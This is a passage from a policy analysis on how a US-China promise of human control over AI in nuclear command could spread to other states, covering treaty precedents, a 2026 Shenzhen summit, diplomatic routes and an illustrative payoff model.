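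When **others can amend** a text, reluctant governments can claim some of it as their own. Mexico and Sweden did this with the NPT, and the blank inspection article gave the Euratom countries something to negotiate. But amendments also helped to defeat the radiological draft, when Sweden's proposal made a small treaty much more controversial. The two powers handled this better in 1968 because they had agreed which articles they would not reopen. The cyber pledge spread without amendments, but it was only a political promise.

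All three successful treaties passed through a standing forum in Geneva, where delegates already knew the subject and one another. The draft treaty on radiological weapons did too, but it was never finished. A forum therefore gives states a place to negotiate a wider agreement, but it cannot make them willing to complete one. It also helped the NPT that its sponsors could move it from a committee that required unanimity to the UN General Assembly, which did not.

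**Side benefits** match the outcomes most closely. In each of the four cases where the agreement spread, other states received technology, trade, protection for their companies or a promise about a weapon they cared about more, while in the two where it did not, they received almost nothing. These benefits did not always require much of the states offering them. In the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, part of what other states received was a promise of later negotiations. The Biological Weapons Convention's promise took 21 years to produce a treaty, and the NPT's has yet to bring about nuclear disarmament, so governments may want something more immediate next time.

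Six cases cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary. A feature unrelated to success that was present or absent in each case by chance, with equal probability, would still match all six outcomes one time in 64. A historian who tried 30 such features would have about a 38% chance (1 − (63/64)³⁰) of finding at least one perfect match. Side benefits are also easier to notice in a treaty already known to have succeeded.

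The choice of cases adds to the problem. It leaves out agreements that two powers never tried to extend. It also leaves out those that spread without a common text, such as the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which other countries copied in separate agreements. Five of the six cases involved Washington and Moscow, and most began when each led an alliance whose members often voted with it. None of the six limited how a government makes decisions about weapons it already has.

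## How could a US-China understanding spread to other states?

An American and Chinese promise on human control could reach other states by at least six routes. Russia could block a P5 statement, a Security Council resolution or a treaty negotiated in Geneva, but not a General Assembly resolution, common wording at a REAIM summit or parallel pledges by India and Pakistan. Russia's attitude therefore matters a great deal. President Putin met Trump and Xi together for the first time on 19 November 2026.

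### The three-way meeting in Shenzhen

Putin and Trump had discussed the idea by telephone on 8 September, according to Qazinform's *Xi, Trump, Putin issue peace declaration at first three-way summit*. Xi hosted the meeting during the APEC summit, a few hours after separate talks with Trump. It lasted just over an hour. Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss cutting nuclear weapons and lowering the risk of their use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Xi called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons.

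The leaders issued a "Declaration toward Peace" with four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. In the two-sentence nuclear point, published in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), they reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, although Trump and Xi had talked about human control of it that same day.

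*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) notes that all three governments published the text, with little difference except the order of the names. Trump and Xi published no text of their own understanding on military AI. They evidently had the time and staff to agree on a written text that day, which suggests that they either could not agree on wording for AI or did not try.

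The sentence about nuclear war is an example of how a promise between two powers can spread. President Reagan used it in 1984, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it jointly in November 1985, and the P5 repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. The sentence was easy to adopt because it did not require governments to change their forces or plans, which also makes it hard to show that it ever restrained any of them.

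Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers. Such a mechanism could handle a stray AI agent as well as a missile launch, but the declaration does not include it. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that Trump did not rule out mutual inspections of the three arsenals as part of a future deal. China still wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each, to make large cuts before it accepts limits on its own stock of just over 600.

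Russian officials lowered expectations the next day. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told Interfax (2026) that there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, either with Washington alone or among the three. He called the declaration a common denominator and a possible starting point. But he said nuclear risks were inseparable from the other factors that affect strategic stability, and that it would be rash to look only at nuclear weapons while new military technologies kept appearing. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue the work but no three-way consultations were scheduled, according to Life.ru (2026).

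Ryabkov's remark about new technologies gives American and Chinese diplomats an opening to raise AI with Russia. The remark also suggests that Russia would make AI part of a longer list of demands, as it did in 2025 when it voted against the UN resolution on nuclear command. Missile defence would be high on that list. In May 2026, days after Trump's visit to Beijing, Russia and China jointly warned that his planned Golden Dome missile shield would have serious consequences for international security, the South China Morning Post reported. If Russia will discuss human control only together with Golden Dome, agreement on even a short sentence about it could take a long time.

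### Routes that Russia could block

A **P5 statement** needs the consent of five governments but no treaty, parliamentary approval or vote. Every P5 state except Russia has already promised, in at least one joint text, to keep nuclear decisions under human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, describes two ways to produce a statement. The five leaders could issue a short text and tell their officials to work out the details, or officials could add AI to the P5's regular talks on nuclear risk, which did not cover it in early 2025, and work towards a declaration. The paper proposes that the Security Council then endorse the declaration before other nuclear-armed states join.

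Russia has been less negative about the P5 than about other formats. In February 2026, Ryabkov said that France and Britain would have to join any multilateral arms control talks (Kommersant, 2026). In October, he said that Russia had no dialogue with the United States on strategic stability, but that the five might hold new consultations as France, their current chair, developed its agenda (Vedomosti). France helped write the 2022 pledge and could add a sentence on human control to that agenda. However, Russia may want to discuss French warheads first, because President Macron announced in March that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal (Perry World House).

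A broader statement would be harder to agree on. The Future of Life Institute wants the statement to cover decision support and communications, which China has not accepted. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an early goal, since experts believe none is yet in service. But such a ban might cover Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing.

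A broad agenda has its own risks. The day after the P5 statement of January 2022, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, asked the five states to discuss outer space, missile defence and "even AI", according to The Japan Times (2022). Rand (2024) warns in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* that overly general talks about AI could be unproductive or even weaken the existing consensus on reducing nuclear risks. This is a good reason to begin with one sentence rather than add "AI" as a new agenda item.

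The five could also each promise a fail-safe review, in which a government checks its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Participants in a dialogue on China run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, showed strong interest in promoting such reviews through the P5 (NTI, 2026). The United States began one in 2022, and Su and colleagues recommend that future reviews also examine failures of AI models. Each government would inspect only itself, so it would not have to show a rival anything, but other governments would have to take the results on trust.

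A **Security Council resolution** would effectively require the P5 to agree first. If they had, endorsement would take little extra work and would extend the promise beyond the five. The Council could call on every state with nuclear weapons to keep humans in control of their use, without naming Israel, which does not confirm that it has any. Such a call would create no legal duty. A binding decision would be a much larger step, since it would subject India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea to a rule written by five rivals or former rivals, and they could reasonably ask who would check the five.

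The third route that Russia could block is a treaty based on identical drafts submitted in Geneva, the method Washington and Moscow used for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nobody could stop the United States and China from submitting the drafts. China and Russia have already taken a joint statement on strategic stability to the Conference on Disarmament. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the statement, and it also appears among the Conference's documents at UNODA. In it, the two countries assign nuclear-weapon states a "special responsibility" for global stability and complain about the conduct of others among the five.

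Turning a draft into a treaty would be much harder than in 1967, because any member of the Conference can now prevent negotiations from starting. The sponsors could take their draft to the General Assembly instead, but they would first have to want a binding treaty, and they have not published any shared wording on the Shenzhen understanding. The US Senate would also have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote. For now, this route is the least realistic of the six.

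### Routes that Russia could not block

The United States and China could submit a joint draft resolution to the General Assembly's First Committee in autumn 2027. Russia could not block it by voting against it. The 118 governments that supported Mexico's resolution on nuclear command would find it awkward to oppose a promise of human control, and Britain and France would have little ground to object because the promise would be narrower than their own pledge.

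China has reason to like the idea. Its recent white paper on arms control has, for the first time, a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang (2026) takes this as a sign that China will be more active on these subjects. The main obstacle is the United States, which has rejected UN texts on both military and civilian AI since 2025. It might accept a single paragraph that created no new process and did not put the subject on the next year's agenda. But other states can propose amendments and pass them by majority vote. If they added warning systems or a demand for disarmament, the United States might vote against its own draft.

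**Common wording in REAIM** would be easier to protect, because governments that dislike a summit document can decline to endorse it. China did not endorse the Seoul *Blueprint*, which had a broader passage on human control, so a future host could use the narrower sentence from Lima instead. Unlike the P5, REAIM can reach a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, as Pakistan's endorsement of the *Blueprint* shows. The host would still have to persuade Washington and Beijing to take an interest again.

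**India and Pakistan** could each publish the same sentence without signing anything together. Both have already accepted, in some form, human control over nuclear use, so neither would have to change its policy. They can also cooperate on nuclear matters when their relations are bad. Under a 1988 agreement, they have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992.

India is more likely to make such a pledge if China has made one, because India's nuclear forces are meant to deter China as well as Pakistan. Pakistan could then match India. Either could refuse, and India in particular may not want to appear to follow a rule that the United States and China wrote for it. India's government would find it easier to defend a statement it wrote and issued itself than its signature on a document drafted by others.

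Su and colleagues also suggest hotlines for AI-related operations, which they think could be particularly relevant to these two countries. AI-generated fake videos and other disinformation spread during the fighting of May 2025. A general who saw a video of his counterpart announcing a missile strike could use the hotline to ask whether the video was real. The hotline would be useful even if neither country ever put AI in its nuclear forces.

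None of these routes is likely to bring in North Korea. It voted against all the UN resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and China is probably the only government with much chance of changing its mind.

### Why a good agreement may not spread

An example with invented figures shows why states might welcome an agreement and still not join it. Suppose that restraint means something demanding, such as keeping AI out of the software that assesses missile warnings, and that each nuclear-armed state that restrains itself loses 4 points. If all nine restrained themselves, each would gain 10 points in safety. If only some do, all nine gain in proportion to the share of the total risk those states account for. The United States accounts for 35% of the risk, China for 30%, Russia for 20% and the other six for 2.5% each.

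If the United States acts alone, it gains 3.5 in safety but gives up 4, a net loss of 0.5. If China joins, the two cover 65% of the risk, and each has a net gain of 6.5 − 4 = 2.5. Russia also gains 6.5 but gives up nothing. If Russia joined, the safety gain would rise to 8.5, but Russia would give up 4 and keep only 4.5. It therefore needs an inducement worth more than 2 to join.

| Who restrains itself | United States | China | Russia | Each of the other six |
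|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| United States and China | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| United States, China and Russia | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| All nine | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The United States and China can therefore start an agreement that benefits them both, but other states do not automatically join. The agreement even removes one reason for Russia to join, because it already makes Russia safer. Russia would rather have only the United States and China restrain themselves (6.5) than have all nine states do so (6).

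The understanding between the United States and China is not entirely stable either. If the United States restrained itself whatever China did, China would get a payoff of 3.5 by staying out and only 2.5 by joining. Each must therefore make its restraint depend on the other's, and each needs a way to notice if the other stops.

Washington and Beijing could offer Russia something in return for joining. Its restraint would be worth 2 to each of them, so they could jointly give it something worth 3 and each still come out ahead. They could also refuse to start without Russia, which would then gain 4.5 by joining and nothing by staying out. But Russia might guess that the two would go ahead anyway, since they gain 2.5 each without it. Insisting on Russia's participation would also let it delay the agreement for as long as it liked, as some of the 44 states named in the nuclear test ban treaty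 have done.

The inducement would have to be something Russia wants and the United States and China can give. Russia's representative at the 2026 NPT review, Andrey Belousov, complained that the United States and its allies had rejected Russian proposals for restraint after the INF and New START treaties ended (Belousov, 2026). A serious answer to one of those proposals might be enough to get a modest promise about AI. Limits on Golden Dome would almost certainly be too large a concession for Washington to make in return for such a promise.

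The six smaller nuclear powers are a harder case. Each would add only 0.25 to its own safety by joining, so it would need an inducement of more than 3.75. All nine states together would gain only 2.25 from its restraint, so the inducement would not be worth offering. But this result assumes that every state gives up the same amount through restraint. A country with few missiles and little automation might give up almost nothing, and if it gave up only 0.2, it would join without any inducement.

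The example also assumes that every state faces the same dangers, whereas Pakistan worries far more about India than about France. If India and Pakistan together caused half of the risk that each faced, each would gain 5 from a mutual pledge and give up 4. They would have a reason to form a second founding pair, whatever Russia did.

The calculation's most serious omission is relative advantage. It counts only how safe each state is, but governments also care whether a rival can act faster than they can. If the United States and China each put the harm of letting Russia keep faster warning software at 3, their gain of 2.5 from acting as a pair would become a loss of 0.5, and the agreement would never start. If Russia also valued that advantage at 3, the inducement it needed would rise from 2 to 5.

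Restraint can also require less sacrifice than the example suggests, because some safeguards protect a country from its own false alarms whatever its rivals do. A bare promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons requires almost no change from leaders, so other states could adopt it without inducement, but for the same reason it would add little safety.

### Objections to leadership by two powers

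Many governments dislike having two or three leaders settle matters that affect everyone. The Straits Times reported that the Shenzhen summit had unnerved smaller countries, which feared that Xi, Trump and Putin wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence. According to Impacto Castex's *Xi, Trump y Putin celebraron una cumbre sobre desarme nuclear*, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the three disagreed about practically everything and so could not agree on anything. He also argued that the world's main powers were the United States, China and the European Union, and questioned the EU's exclusion. His objection is about who counts as a great power, and including the EU would still not give countries such as Mexico or Kenya a voice.

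The United States and China do not need other states' permission to restrain themselves, and a promise that binds only the two of them takes no rights from others. The objection that other states had no say becomes much stronger if the two try to make their wording binding on everyone, especially through the Security Council. In that case, other states should be able to amend it.

Some officials from non-nuclear states have also said in closed meetings that a principle of human control might make a *human* decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Su and colleagues report that doubts about the principle among non-nuclear states led the United States to drop its clause on nuclear command from the Political Declaration in 2023. Drafters could at least partly address this concern by adding that the promise does not affect any state's view on whether using nuclear weapons is lawful.

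**A weak text could also become the most that states are willing to promise.** If the P5 adopted the narrow Lima sentence, American, British and French officials could treat it as the new standard and quietly drop their broader 2022 pledge. Some experts already call promises of human control "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they come with benchmarks.

A clause stating that the new text does not replace any broader commitment would reduce this danger. The three governments could also repeat their 2022 pledge on the day they signed the weaker text. Without a weak common text there would probably be none, since Russia and China have not accepted the stronger version in four years. But supporters of the weak text should be able to name the next step, because governments have added little to the promise about nuclear war since 1985.

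Agreements between leaders depend on those leaders, and the Shenzhen summit owed much to Trump's personal interest, which his successor may not share. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, told reporters before the summit that more was needed than "diplomatic theatre" and that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. Extending the promise to other states would make it somewhat less dependent on individual leaders. An American president might face few questions for dropping a private understanding with Xi, but would have to explain to two allies why he or she had dropped a statement by five governments.

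Talks between two powers may also draw attention away from forums open to all states. Washington and Beijing began their AI dialogue in the same year that both declined to endorse the REAIM document. But both had already rejected texts in those wider forums before 2026, so the forums would probably have lost American support anyway. A useful test will be whether the two governments bring anything from their dialogue to the UN.

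### What middle powers and non-nuclear states can do

Other states can offer a place to talk without waiting for the great powers to invite them. From 2022 to 2024, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) and the Strategic Foresight Group brought together experts from all the P5 countries for a series of meetings, which came to focus on AI in nuclear command. GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) describes the project, which was inspired by a peace manifesto issued in Normandy and partly funded by the Swiss foreign ministry and the region of Normandy. The group held four in-person roundtables while official contacts among the five countries were breaking down. The experts could not commit their governments, but they produced much of the framework that the Future of Life Institute published.

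Middle powers can also draft the wording on human control. If South Korea, the Netherlands and Mexico used the same sentence in their UN resolutions, and the next REAIM host used it too, nuclear-armed governments would have one wording to study and fewer excuses for choosing between versions. The sponsors could start from the Lima sentence, which China and the United States have already accepted, and put stronger language in separate paragraphs so that states could vote on each separately.

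Su and colleagues propose a UN study of AI in nuclear forces, which a majority in the General Assembly could order. The UN would ask all governments which risks they consider most urgent. Russia might refuse to answer, but even a partial set of replies would show which states already agree. The study would also let India and Pakistan state their positions without joining an NPT body.

Countries that rely on American nuclear protection have more direct access. Some host radars or ground stations that send data to American missile warning systems, and some discuss nuclear planning with Washington. Australia, Japan or Germany could ask privately whether AI will process the data from their territory, and who will check its conclusions before they reach the president. They could also ask for a sentence on human control in the next alliance communiqué. American officials would have to prepare an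 answer, though it would probably stay secret.

Non-nuclear states can also make promises, because their weapons can now threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck Russian bombers at their bases, and some nuclear-armed states have begun to account for such threats in their doctrines. A group of non-nuclear states could pledge never to let an autonomous weapon or an AI agent attack nuclear command systems without a human order. They could trade this pledge for promises from the nuclear powers. Some countries would probably reject a wider ban on striking nuclear-capable forces. Ukraine would have good reason to refuse, since Russia also uses its nuclear-capable bombers to attack Ukrainian cities.

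Pacific navies could do something similar. In 2014, members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of naval chiefs, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters between ships. China, France, Russia and the United States all take part in the symposium. Su and colleagues suggest extending the code to cover AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Australia, Japan or Singapore could draft an annex on how uncrewed vessels should behave near submarines and warships, and the four nuclear powers could adopt it without first settling their disputes about warheads, missile shields or who should take part in negotiations.
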